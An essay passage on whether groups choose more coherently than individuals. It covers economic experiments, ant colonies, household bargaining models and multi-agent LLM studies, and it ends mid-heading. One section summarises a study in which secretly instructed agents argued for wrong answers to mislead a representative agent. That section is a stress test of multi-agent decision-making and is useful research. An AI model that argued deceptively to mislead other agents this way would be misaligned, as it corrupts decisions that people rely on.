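Two reviews from 2012 are much more favourable to groups when the task is a game. Charness and Sutter's *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* and Kugler, Kausel and Kocher's *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?* both conclude that groups are more likely than individuals to follow the standard predictions of game theory. But for expected utility, the *Suggested further reading* list that accompanies Charness and Sutter's article reports no systematic difference between groups and individuals. The list cites the experiment by Bone and colleagues and the 2007 version of the Bonn study, so it adds no new evidence to the results above.

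For decisions without an opponent, Kugler and colleagues found mixed results. Groups were less overconfident than individuals in one experiment and less prone to hindsight bias in another. But they were more likely to keep putting money into a failing project, and they were more swayed by a decoy, an inferior third option that changes which of the other two people prefer. The decoy result is the most relevant to coherence, and it is evidence that groups are less consistent than individuals.

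The standard predictions of game theory assume that players reason well and care only about their own money, but a coherence test doesn't assume selfishness. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The standard prediction is that the proposer offers the smallest possible amount and the other player accepts. Individuals offer about 40 per cent on average, and groups of three offer less. A proposer who offers 40 per cent because she cares about fairness can be coherent, since her utility function may include the other player's share. Groups' offers are closer to the prediction, but groups may simply be greedier or less worried about a refusal.

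The dictator game removes the worry about refusal, because the other player has to accept whatever comes. In one experiment, groups of three gave almost 40 per cent less than individuals did, which suggests that the groups wanted something different, not that they were more consistent. (An experiment with groups of two found no significant difference.)

Other games do test reasoning. In the guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If all the players reason perfectly and expect the others to do the same, they all pick 0. Groups start no closer to 0 than individuals but approach it faster over the following rounds. Kugler and colleagues suggest that groups understand new games better because members can catch each other's errors. But a player who picks 33 may still be coherent, because 33 is the best choice for someone who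 expects the others to pick at random.

### A test with budgets

A more direct comparison would give individuals and groups the same budgets and calculate the CCEI for each. Cai (2025) registered an experiment of this kind, *Collective Rationality*, in October 2025, and planned to use 40 groups of three and 40 groups of five. The 320 participants were each to divide points between two accounts at 25 randomly generated exchange rates, first alone and then in a group. The experiment was due to finish at the end of 2025, but no results appear to have been published.

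In the group stage, each member was to record a private choice before every joint decision. The researchers could then check whether a simple rule, such as taking the middle choice, would have given the group the same CCEI without discussion. No participants were to work alone throughout, so the effect of the group would be hard to separate from the effect of practice. With only two accounts, the experiment would also be a weak test of transitivity, as the two-good experiment with GPT-3.5 was.

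### Consistency without a shared point of view

An ant colony can be more consistent than its members without any ant taking an overall view. Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, let *Temnothorax* ants choose between two nest sites, with or without an unattractive decoy. The decoy changed which of the two sites lone ants preferred, but not which one whole colonies preferred. The colonies had therefore suppressed a systematic error as well as random ones. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, describe a possible explanation. A scout in a colony usually inspects only one site and recruits other ants to it more readily if the site is good, whereas a lone ant has to visit the sites and compare them, and a decoy can interfere with that comparison.

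Some collective processes do not give this protection. In *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011) modelled groups whose members are drawn to options that others have already chosen. When this pull is strong, adding an option can change how often the group picks the best one. They suggest that *Temnothorax* colonies stay consistent because their recruitment exerts only a weak pull.

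*Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality* (Yamamoto and Hasegawa, 2017) describes an even simpler mechanism that can produce transitive choices. Each member accepts or rejects an option according to its own threshold. Suppose ten ants have thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and each accepts any nest whose quality is at least its threshold. Nests of quality 7, 5 and 2 then get seven, five and two acceptances. If the colony always picks the nest with the most acceptances, its choices must be transitive, and the number of acceptances serves as its utility function. This happens without any ant ranking the nests or any process in the colony finding and resolving conflicts.

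Voting among people can produce consistency just as mechanically. Baillon and colleagues give the example of a population in which 40 per cent always play safe, 30 per cent switch from safe to risky, and 30 per cent switch from risky to safe. Only 40 per cent satisfy expected utility theory, but 56.8 per cent of randomly drawn groups of three would, because members who switch in opposite directions cancel out. When most switchers move in the same direction, as in the earlier example, voting makes groups less consistent than their members. In both cases the outcome depends on how the members' errors are distributed, and it would be the same if the three people never met.

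A group's consistency is therefore better evidence of a common point of view if it exceeds what a vote on the members' separate answers would produce and the members' own answers change to match the group's. The dominance results come closest to meeting both conditions. But everyone in that experiment already wanted more money, so the discussion only had to correct a mistake about how to get it. A cost agent, a speed agent and a security agent have different goals, so their situation is more like the Allais problems, where the members differed in how much risk they would accept and discussion produced no lasting gain in consistency.

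## Can choices show how many decision makers are inside a group?

A group that fails GARP may contain several decision makers with different goals or one careless decision maker, and we cannot tell which from the failure alone. Economists who study families address this by testing two models on the same purchases. The unitary model treats a couple as one buyer maximising one fixed utility function. The collective model gives each partner a separate utility function and assumes only that the outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning no other purchase within the budget would make one partner better off without making the other worse off.

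Under standard assumptions, an efficient couple, Ann and Ben, buys whatever gives the highest value of

μ × (Ann's utility) + (1 − μ) × (Ben's utility)

within its budget. The number μ, called the Pareto weight, lies between 0 and 1 and measures Ann's bargaining power. If μ never changes, this sum is itself a fixed utility function, so the couple's purchases look just like those of a single buyer. The two models come apart only when μ moves. Purchases can therefore reveal a second decision maker only if the balance of power shifts while the investigator is watching.

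### Price effects in both directions

Suppose the price of food rises slightly, and the buyer receives just enough extra money to afford the old purchases. Any change in what the buyer then chooses is a compensated price effect. If the buyer maximises one utility function, a small compensated rise in the price of food changes purchases of transport by as much as an equal compensated rise in the price of transport changes purchases of food. Economists call this Slutsky symmetry, and the full table of compensated effects the Slutsky matrix. Symmetry holds because both effects are the same second derivative of a single function, the lowest cost of reaching a given level of utility. With only two goods, the budget forces the effects to be equal, so a test needs at least three.

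Say Ann and Ben spend 400 a month on food, transport and clothes, each priced at 1 per unit. Both spend half their share of the money on food. Ann spends three-eighths of hers on transport and one-eighth on clothes, and Ben does the reverse. If they always split the money equally, they buy 200 units of food, 100 of transport and 100 of clothes. If the price of food rises by 1 per cent, they need 2 more in compensation to afford the same goods, and they spend a quarter of it on transport, which buys 0.5 units. If the price of transport rises by 1 per cent instead, they need 1 more and spend half of it on food, which also buys 0.5 units.

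Now suppose Ann works in a food shop, and her influence at home grows when food becomes more expensive relative to other goods. A 1 per cent rise in the price of food raises her share of the money from 50 to 51 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in either of the other prices lowers it to 49.5 per cent. Each percentage point she gains moves 4 units of money from Ben to her, so the couple buys one more unit of transport and one fewer of clothes. The table gives the rounded total change in units bought for each compensated price rise of 1 per cent.

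| Change in purchases of | Food dearer | Transport dearer | Clothes dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | −1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Transport | +1.5 | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| Clothes | −0.5 | +0.75 | −0.25 |

A higher food price now raises demand for transport by 1.5 units, but a higher transport price raises demand for food by only 0.5 units. The effects are also asymmetric for the other two pairs of goods, even though Ann and Ben each have consistent tastes and waste nothing.

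Shifting power adds +1, −0.5 and −0.5 to the transport row, −1, +0.5 and +0.5 to the clothes row, and nothing to the food row. This extra matrix has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same three numbers. The same holds for any two efficient bargainers, because prices can break the symmetry only by changing μ, and a given change in μ always changes purchases in the same proportions. The Slutsky matrix is therefore Σ + uv′, where Σ is symmetric, u lists how purchases respond to μ, and v lists how μ responds to each compensated price rise. With k members, the weights add up to 1, so only k − 1 of them are independent and the extra matrix has rank at most k − 1. For three members, it can have rank two.

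In principle, an investigator can use the rank to infer a minimum number of decision makers, but this requires many goods. With three or four goods, a symmetry test can rule out one decision maker, but the rank condition cannot rule out two, because any asymmetry the budget allows fits two bargainers. Ruling out two requires at least five goods, and ruling out three requires at least seven.

### Couples, single people and a rival explanation

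Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, derived the rank condition and applied it to Canadian surveys of household spending. They rejected symmetry for two-person households but not for people living alone. They did not reject any of the collective model's restrictions for the couples. The single people serve as a control group, because a general fault in the price data or the statistics would probably have led to a rejection of symmetry for them too.

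The couples' result depends on the assumed demand equations, since the wrong equations can cause a rejection. How much it shows also depends on whether a different kind of household would have failed the rank condition. Lechene and Preston (2000), in *Departures from Slutsky Symmetry in Noncooperative Household Demand Models*, worked out what happens when two partners do not cooperate. Each partner decides how much of their own income to spend on private goods and on shared goods such as heating, taking the other's spending as given. If both contribute to every shared good, the departure from symmetry has a rank of at most two. The rank is generally higher if one partner leaves some shared goods to the other. It is at most one if the partners have identical tastes, and with some simple utility functions there is no departure from symmetry.

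So a departure of rank two could come from three people who bargain efficiently or from two who don't cooperate. The rank puts a lower limit on the number of decision makers only if the investigator has other reasons to think the group is efficient. A system of AI agents with separate instructions may not be.

### Testing Russian couples without demand equations

In 2007, Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen developed a version of the collective test that needs only purchases and prices, not demand equations. It checks whether any way of dividing each purchase between the partners would make both of them consistent. If the couple bought X when it could have afforded Y, at least one partner must like X at least as much as Y. If Ann prefers X to Z and Ben prefers Y to Z, then when the couple bought Z, it must not have cost more than X and Y together. Otherwise, the couple could have bought X and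 Y instead and pleased both partners. A couple can fail the test only if the data include at least three goods and three purchases.

Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2009), in *Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making*, applied the test to a Russian survey that recorded what each household spent on 21 kinds of goods in eight rounds between 1994 and 2003. All 108 single people satisfied GARP. Of the 148 couples, 31 (21 per cent) failed GARP, but all 148 passed the collective test.

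That clean pass is very weak evidence by itself. The loosest version of the collective model lets either partner control the whole budget on each occasion, so it requires only that the purchases can be split into two groups that each satisfy GARP. Simulated buyers who chose at random failed this version only 0.05 per cent of the time. The shared purchasing account whose two agents took turns would also pass, although nothing in it reconciles the agents' aims.

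The stricter versions are more informative. Cherchye and colleagues fixed how unequally the partners could split the money, let either partner have the larger share on each occasion, and counted how many couples failed. The last column applies their failure rates for random buyers to 148 households to give the number expected to fail.

| Split of the money | Couples that failed | Random buyers expected to fail |
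|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 31 | 19 |
| 49.5–50.5 | 19 | 17 |
| 49–51 | 16 | 15 |
| 47–53 | 5 | 9 |
| 45–55 | 1 | 6 |
| 40–60 | 0 | 3 |

With a fixed 50–50 split, the test is the same as GARP, and real couples did worse than random buyers. Allowing the split to vary by a few percentage points removed nearly all the couples' failures but left about a third of the random buyers'. I would expect that pattern if small shifts in power caused the failures.

 

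Cherchye and colleagues put more weight on another measure of power, the chance that at least one of the 148 random buyers would fail. At a 40–60 split, this is still 96 per cent. But testing a single multi-agent system is like testing one household, for which the chance is about 2 per cent. The investigator would need far more than eight purchases, at prices chosen so that a random buyer would be likely to fail.

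### Do people want the same things as a couple?

Attributing a couple's failure to a shift in power assumes that the partners' own tastes stay fixed. Cherchye and colleagues support this assumption by noting that the single people were all consistent over the same years. Many economists go further and use single people's purchases to infer what each partner in a couple wants.

Hubner (2026) tested this second assumption in *It's complicated*. The method checks whether a real couple's purchases would still be collectively rational if the partners had the tastes revealed by a particular single man and single woman. With three goods and three periods, only 2,996 of the 2,097,152 possible combinations of purchasing patterns pass. If tastes are distributed the same way among single and partnered people, some mixture of those 2,996 combinations must reproduce how often each pattern occurs in the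 data.

In a Dutch survey of 605 couples and 463 single people, no mixture came close to fitting the data, and the p-value rounds to zero. The other evidence gives weaker support to Hubner's conclusion that the data from all three countries count against stable tastes. At the 5 per cent level, the test rejected stability in two of ten sets of years in Russia and four of ten sets of quarters in Spain, where the samples had 4 to 15 single people. Results for shared goods such as housing were also more mixed.

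Even the Dutch result has two possible explanations, because the test compares different people. Living with a partner may change what people want, or people with certain tastes may be more likely to find a partner. With AI agents, an investigator can distinguish between these explanations by running the same agent alone and in the group.

### Moving power without changing the options

One way to find a second decision maker is to change what economists call a distribution factor, which affects the balance of power but not tastes, prices or total spending. This is faster and more direct than waiting for prices to shift the balance of power. Examples of distribution factors include divorce law, the local ratio of men to women, and which partner receives the income. If a couple pools its income, paying a benefit to Ann instead of Ben does not change what they buy. Browning and Chiappori rejected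 income pooling for their Canadian couples.

Many researchers have treated such a result as a rejection of the unitary model. Browning, Chiappori and Lechene (2006), in *Collective and unitary models*, showed that this is a mistake if "unitary" means that some household utility function explains the purchases. Everything depends on what moves the Pareto weight:

| The Pareto weight depends on | Does a distribution factor change purchases? | Are price effects symmetric? |
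|---|---|---|
| Prices, total spending and distribution factors | Yes | No |
| Prices and total spending | No | No |
| Distribution factors | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing | No | Yes |

In one example of the third row, μ depends only on who receives the income. While Ann receives it, μ is constant and the couple acts like a single buyer. When Ben receives it, μ has a different constant value and the couple acts like a different single buyer. Price effects are symmetric in both cases, yet the couple does not pool its income. In the second row, the couple pools its income but fails symmetry. Income pooling is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a unitary model. Browning and colleagues find it hard to imagine a bargaining process that fits the second row, and they acknowledge that many economists would not call the third row unitary.

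Pooling does not show that a couple cooperates, either. In Lechene and Preston's model, if some of Ben's income goes to Ann instead, she contributes more to the shared goods and he contributes less. Their total purchases stay the same as long as both still contribute to every shared good.

A test that uses a small transfer can also fail to detect a real difference in power. Browning and colleagues give an example in which μ stays at 0.5 while the distribution factor is between 0.25 and 0.75, and μ changes only when the factor is outside that range. Wages raise another difficulty. *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply* (2026) estimates that in Austria, a 1 per cent rise in one partner's wage raises that partner's Pareto weight by 1.1 per cent for men and 1.5 per cent for women. But a wage is also the price of an hour not worked, so changing it can alter the household's options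 as well as the balance of power.

### Applying the method to AI agents

Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025) adapt the collective test to machines in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, using it to check whether a group of drones tracked by radar is coordinating. The radar's settings replace prices, and the drones' manoeuvres replace purchases. The investigator observes each drone separately, which makes the test much simpler than it is for couples. According to their tutorial, *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks* (2025), the data pass if Afriat's inequalities have a solution for every agent.

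But each of those inequalities involves only one agent, so three agents that never communicated would also pass if each spent its own budget sensibly at the same prices. The test can rule out efficient coordination under the model's assumptions, but passing it does not show that the agents coordinated.

No published study appears to have tested groups of language-model agents for Slutsky symmetry, or to have changed which agent holds the budget and measured the effect on joint purchases. Any description of how such tests would work is therefore inferred from the household research.

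Testing the purchasing system with its cost, speed and security agents would require a budget and at least five goods, such as computing time, data, software, technical support and security audits. The investigator could raise one price at a time and add exactly enough money to keep the old purchases affordable, whereas economists have to estimate the effects of such compensated price changes from surveys. The baseline and five price rises would be repeated with each of the three agents holding the budget, giving 18 conditions. At 100 runs per condition, the test would take 1,800 runs of the whole system.

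If the agents drew lots for control of the budget, their average purchases could show symmetric price effects, just as averages can satisfy GARP. The investigator should therefore also examine individual runs.

Changing the budget holder is probably the more revealing part of the experiment, because it does not rely on price changes to shift power between the agents. The goods, prices, total budget and information would stay the same. If purchases shifted towards security whenever the security agent held the budget, more than one set of aims would be influencing the system, even if its price effects were symmetric under each holder. If purchases did not shift, the agents might have the same aims, a coordinator might be overruling them, or holding the budget might not give an agent any real control over purchases.

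The agents might also undo the assignment. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), four identical agents could each read one message or transfer that right to another agent. Most gave it away, and in about a third of cases one agent collected enough rights to read every fact. Accuracy was 18 percentage points higher than in groups that could not make transfers. Because the budget was for reading, the transfers changed which agents had information as well as which had power. A purchasing experiment would have to prevent transfers or record which agent spent the money.

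*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) reports the closest experiment on authority. Two kinds of team, with the same models in the same roles, wrote reports on the same 43 laptops. In one, a manager agent could order other agents to revise their work up to twice. In the other, it could only comment. Reports from teams whose manager could order revisions used 53 per cent more hedging words and scored slightly lower for usefulness, 4.62 out of 5 against 4.72. Those teams' first drafts were indistinguishable from the other teams' reports, so the difference seems to come from the revisions the manager ordered. But this manager also read the team's whole record, while the other saw only the latest piece of work, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of authority. It also measured the quality of reports rather than preferences.

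Asking the agents who decided would not be a reliable substitute for examining their choices. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that how responsible agents said they were had little relation to how much they compromised. Agents in pairs moved towards their partners' choices about as much as people did, but showed little of the mutual adjustment found in human pairs. A simple persona also changed how much risk they took.

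That last finding suggests a problem with the budget experiment, because telling an agent that it holds the budget might change its preferences as well as its power. The investigator can check for this by giving each agent the same message when it buys alone. The investigator should also test a single model with all three agents' instructions at the same prices, as a counterpart to the single people in the Canadian surveys. If its price effects are just as asymmetric as the group's, the group's asymmetry is not evidence of several decision makers.

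## Does a group of AI agents choose the same way when the question or the procedure changes?

Framing tests check for framing invariance, the requirement that rewording the options should not change the choice. In the classic test, an outbreak threatens 600 people. People tend to prefer a safe programme when its outcome is described as 200 people saved, but to gamble when the same outcome is described as 400 deaths. *CoBRA* (2025) describes this problem and adapts it for language models.

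Procedure invariance means making the same choice when only the way of reaching it changes. A tester has few procedures to vary with a single chooser, but with a group can change who speaks first, how many members take part and who writes the final answer.

### Three places a failure can start

The purchasing system can fail these tests for three reasons, and an investigator needs a different comparison to find each.

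A group may choose differently under two wordings because its members do. Suppose each agent picks A 60 per cent of the time under one wording and 40 per cent under the other. If three such agents vote independently and the majority decides, the group picks A 65 per cent of the time under the first wording and 35 per cent under the second. With 101 agents, the figures are about 98 and 2 per cent. Voting enlarges the effect here, but an investigator can trace it to the members by asking each agent alone. Voting can also hide such an effect. If the change in wording moves each agent from 90 per cent to 70, a group of 101 picks A almost every time under both wordings.

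The aggregation rule may cause the group's inconsistency. When the purchasing agents voted on two suppliers at a time, the supplier that entered the voting last always won, although no agent changed its ranking. To check for this, the investigator can collect the agents' separate answers once and apply the rule to them in several ways.

If neither check finds the cause, the remaining explanation is the interaction between the agents. Each agent gives the same answer on its own every time, but the group's discussion leads to a different choice when a different agent speaks first. In this case, the investigator has to compare the group's choice with the result of a vote on the members' separate answers.

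### One vote in two wordings

In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models from 11 families two versions of a life-or-death vote. In the first version, anyone who chooses option A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if fewer than half of people choose B. In the second, those who chose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. Each model answered each version 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3 per cent of answers to the first version and 68.8 per cent of answers to the second.

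The two versions are only roughly equivalent, although Wang and Zhang call them logically equivalent. If exactly half choose B, the first version implies that everyone lives, while the second gives no outcome. Only the first includes the condition that every living human must vote. The second also does not specify that people who choose A will survive if A wins. Most readers would infer that they do, and a tie among billions of voters is too unlikely to matter, so these differences do not justify a shift of 64 percentage points. They may still help explain it, because a model that misses the implied safety of A is in effect answering a different question. The gap between the versions was 25 points in answers with visible reasoning and 76 points in answers without it. That comparison was exploratory, and the models that reasoned may have differed from the rest in other ways.

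Another weakness of the task as a framing test is that whether B saves anyone depends on what other people choose. If everyone reads the same wording, the wording is a clue to what the others will do. A model with the goal of saving lives could therefore choose B when the wording invites cooperation and A when it does not, without being inconsistent. A cleaner test would use a choice whose outcome doesn't depend on anyone else.

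Each agent answered alone, with no memory of earlier trials, and nobody counted the answers as a vote. The experiment is therefore 82 tests of single models, and any failure is by an individual model. If someone had counted the valid answers as one election, B would have lost with 5 per cent under the first wording and won with 77 per cent under the second, but that reversal would have come from changes in the members' answers, not from the counting. Sensitivity to the wording varied by model family. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's went from 25 per cent to 35, a change small enough to be due to chance. Wang and Zhang suggest that isolation makes framing effects larger, but they did not test agents that could talk to one another.

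### Who speaks first

Changing the speaking order isolates the effect of interaction better. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) ran debates between one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, and the majority of their final answers became the group's answer. Across ten model pairings and four sets of multiple-choice questions, when the stronger model spoke after the weaker ones instead of before them, it had much less influence and the groups were less accurate.

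To measure influence, Xu and colleagues took the questions on which the two models disagreed when asked alone, and counted how often the group adopted the stronger model's answer. Speaking order cannot affect what a model answers alone, so a vote on the separate answers would have given the same result in both conditions. The voting rule was also the same, so the interaction caused the failure. The cause may not be purely an advantage of speaking first, though, because when the stronger model spoke last, it also faced two copies of the other model that had probably already agreed with each other. An experiment with three different models could separate the two explanations.

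Xu and colleagues also found that an agent gained influence when they instructed it to be less agreeable. Giving the security agent this instruction may therefore increase the weight of security in the firm's purchases without changing how any agent ranks the suppliers.

Order effects can fade if the discussion continues. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), researchers had a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent debate in all six possible speaking orders. In the early rounds, all the agents leaned towards whichever partisan had spoken first. By the closing remarks, attitudes were about the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened. A group might therefore fail a test of speaking order after one round but pass it later. In Xu and colleagues' debates, however, the effect remained after four rounds.

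### Does discussion reduce a bias?

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have given the same AI agents a framing problem first alone and then as a group. Studies of single agents disagree on whether more reasoning reduces bias. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), which simulated price negotiations, a reasoning model was less prone to anchoring, the pull of whatever number or opinion comes first. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested anchoring, framing and four other biases in 30 written decisions and found no reliable decline in bias as models reasoned for longer. Making the model restate the anchor before answering did reduce anchoring on every item that tested for it.

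The closest test of a group before and after discussion concerns other biases. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano build share portfolios, and six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judge answers that those two models had written. The agents first answered separately and then saw one another's answers over several rounds. At low sampling temperatures, which make a model's output less random, a modest initial bias became a consensus within a round or two. The portfolios concentrated on American shares, and the judges favoured answers from their own model. At higher temperatures, the groups were less susceptible to the bias.

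Okawa explains this with an equation that physicists use for magnets. Let m be the group's average opinion, from −1 (everyone chooses the second option) to 1 (everyone chooses the first). In the next round, the average becomes

tanh((J × m + h) / T)

where h is each agent's own lean, J is its tendency to conform, and T is the amount of randomness. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. Take a slight lean of 0.05 and a randomness of 0.5. Agents that ignore one another (J = 0) choose the favoured option 55 per cent of the time. If J is 1, the same agents end up choosing it 98 per cent of the time. With the randomness raised to 2, conforming agents settle at only 52 or 53 per cent. The equation describes very large groups, and in small ones the change is more gradual.

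Voting cannot explain Okawa's result, because bias was measured as an average over the agents' own answers. The growth in bias must come from the interaction or from answering repeatedly. An investigator could separate these by having one copy of the model answer the same number of times while seeing only its own earlier answers. This control matters because two copies that share a default view could both drift towards it without persuading each other, and appear to have reached agreement. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the effect of a partner's opinions from a model's own pull towards a default view on the topic.

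Discussion does not always enlarge a bias. The simulated jurors in *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) mostly kept their first positions, so discussion would have left any bias roughly unchanged. By contrast, Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found that an agent's confidence in the correct answer could rise above every member's starting level, which could not result from averaging the starting opinions.

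Much seems to depend on whether the agents in a group differ. Okawa found that groups of dissimilar agents resisted biased consensus. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had panels of three to seven AI judges decide which of two claims about science or technology was true. Neither deliberation nor voting significantly improved accuracy. When all the judges were alike, correct minorities gave way more often than incorrect ones, even if the correct judges had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. A firm that builds its purchasing system from copies of one model may therefore get fewer voting cycles but more discussions that strengthen a shared mistake.

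### Moral judgments alone and in groups

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, compared the moral judgments of six models alone and in groups. The main dilemmas ask whether it is acceptable to harm someone for a greater benefit. The harm is direct in "personal" dilemmas, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, and indirect in "impersonal" ones, such as flipping a switch. In the solo condition, a model wrote one private argument and rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the model were told to seek consensus and discussed the dilemma for six rounds. Each copy then wrote a private argument and rating.

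On personal dilemmas, being in a group multiplied the odds that a model would rate an act above any given point on the scale by about 1.8. For example, a model that rated an act above 4 half the time on its own would do so about 64 per cent of the time after a discussion. Groups of two and three did not differ reliably. Separate estimates for the six models ranged from 1.8 for GPT-4.1, where the shift was reliable only in groups of three, to 5.2 for Gemma 3. Ratings on impersonal dilemmas did not change significantly, which suggests that groups do not simply rate everything higher.

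In one published discussion, two agents rated a parent's decision to choose a child when an enemy forces the parent to give up one of two children or lose both. Their successive ratings rose from 2 to 3, 4 and 5, then stayed at 5. Each agent praised the other's latest increase and cited it to support its own.

The groups did not vote, so an aggregation rule did not make them more permissive. But the design does not fully separate the effect of interaction from that of the members' own reasoning, because the solo model reflected once and the groups wrote for six rounds. A solo model that reconsidered the dilemma six times might also have become more permissive. Giving a solo model a finished discussion to read would test whether the arguments are enough to produce the shift in a model that doesn't take part.

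Keshmirian and colleagues also tested why the ratings rose. Human groups show a similar shift, which a 2025 experiment they cite traces to greater sensitivity to consequences rather than weaker respect for moral rules or less reluctance to act. The pattern varied across their models. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when doing so produced the best outcome. The shift in groups of Llama 3.3 is hard to call utilitarian, because they also became more favourable to acts with the worst outcomes.

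Another explanation they propose, that groups become more impartial between strangers and family, is doubtful. Their estimates for individual models show that impartiality fell in three models and did not reliably change in the other three, while willingness to do direct harm for a good end rose in five of the six. The plus and minus signs on these estimates may be unreliable, since elsewhere they describe some negative estimates as increases. The shift in ratings is much better established than any explanation for it.

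A model can coherently change its rating after a discussion, because the discussion may raise an argument the model missed on its own. But copies of one model have the same training and read the same dilemma, so they have no new facts to share. If the group's verdict differs predictably from the solo verdict, at least one of the two procedures gives some consideration the wrong weight by the model's own standards.

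### Adding members

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) varied the number of agents from one to many thousands. The agents play a naming game in which two copies of a model meet at random and each picks one of two words. Both gain 100 points if they pick the same word, whichever it is, and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, and the game continues until nearly all the agents use the same word.

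Larger groups were more predictable, and beyond a certain size every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size varied from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A group's choice could also differ from its members' initial leaning. When the options were "straight" and "gay", a single copy of Llama 3.1 leaned towards "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

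Counting votes could explain why larger groups are more predictable, but not this reversal. If every copy leans towards "straight" and votes independently of the others, "straight" is more likely to win in a group of any odd size. The reversal must therefore come from how agents respond to what they have seen others do.

How an agent responds to its past meetings is still a property of that agent, and an investigator can measure it without assembling a group. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five meetings can have 1,365 different histories. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after each history, then used those probabilities to simulate large groups. The simulations closely matched groups that ran the models themselves. The usual test of individual members had missed the reversal because it starts with an empty memory. Investigators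 could learn more about a purchasing agent by also asking what it would choose after reading various messages from the other agents. This would be much harder than in the two-word case because free conversation has an enormous number of possible histories.

### Leaving the answer to one member

In many systems, one representative agent reads what the others have written and then decides. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave the representative five opinions to read, some from agents secretly instructed to argue for a wrong answer. The questions covered social stereotypes, academic subjects and the choice of software tools, and each had one correct answer.

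With five honest advisers, the representative did about as well as it did alone, or slightly better. Most models withstood one or two misleading advisers, but their accuracy fell sharply with three. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell below 10 per cent when all five were misleading. Using a reasoning model as the representative did not remove the problem. The models in the main experiments are fairly old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

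Following a majority is not necessarily incoherent, because agreement among three advisers is usually some evidence and the representative did not know that anyone meant to mislead it. Varying the length of an adviser's argument is a better test of invariance. When a single misleading adviser expanded its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on questions where the text supplied the correct answer. The longer argument may have contained more reasons, so a cleaner test would have the adviser give the same reasons in more words.

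In this design, the investigator can find the source of a wrong final answer by asking the representative alone and counting the advisers' answers. If the representative is right alone and most advisers are right, the error comes from how the representative reads the advisers' answers. If most advisers are wrong, a majority vote would also have failed. Having a different member make the final decision would test the procedure more directly, since the same reports should lead to the same contract whoever writes the answer.

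### Discussion compared with averaging

The clinic experiment by Boresta and colleagues has the control that most of the other studies lack. Three copies of a small Qwen model, acting as intake, provider and scheduler, rated waiting time, idle time and overtime on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers then ran three procedures from the same starting scores. In the first, the agents saw each other's scores and revised their own for three rounds. In the second, they also exchanged arguments. In the third, the agents did nothing further, and a formula moved every score 35 per cent of the way towards the group's average in each round.

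Under each of four conditions, the researchers checked whether each of the three agents still gave its own role's concern more weight than the other agents did, making 12 checks in total. They also measured how much the agents raised the relevant score when the clinic's waits or overtime grew.

| Procedure | Role difference kept | Unclear | Reversed | Rise when waits grow | Rise when overtime grows |
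|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.59 | 2.51 |
| Exchanging scores | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| Exchanging scores and arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 | 0.19 | 1.27 |
| Averaging by formula | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.59 | 2.51 |

The formula has a perfect record because its arithmetic draws the scores together without changing their order or average, so it cannot reverse a difference between roles or weaken the group's average response to the clinic. The comparison still shows that the losses in the middle rows come from how the agents respond to one another, since compromise is possible without those losses.

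One possible reason is that the agents were attending to each other rather than to the clinic. In the second and third rounds with arguments, 96 per cent of turns cited a point that another agent had made. When the researchers had lengthened the waits, only 9 per cent of turns cited the waiting time. Discussion did not always bring the agents closer to agreement. When overtime was high, their relative weights were about twice as far apart after discussion as before.

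A second experiment found that individual agents often changed their choice when the order of the options was reversed. The agents chose between plans for an emergency department, where shorter waits required longer opening hours for a minor injuries unit. Each agent saw every pair of plans in both orders. Agents running on a 9-billion-parameter model picked the same plan both times for only 19 to 26 per cent of pairs, and agents running on a 27-billion-parameter model did so for 29 to 61 per cent. In extra questions where one plan had both shorter waits and shorter hours, the smaller model chose the worse plan in 6 of 30 cases, always when the better plan came second. A group of such agents would inherit this sensitivity to order even before its members exchanged any messages.

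### Is it still the same group?

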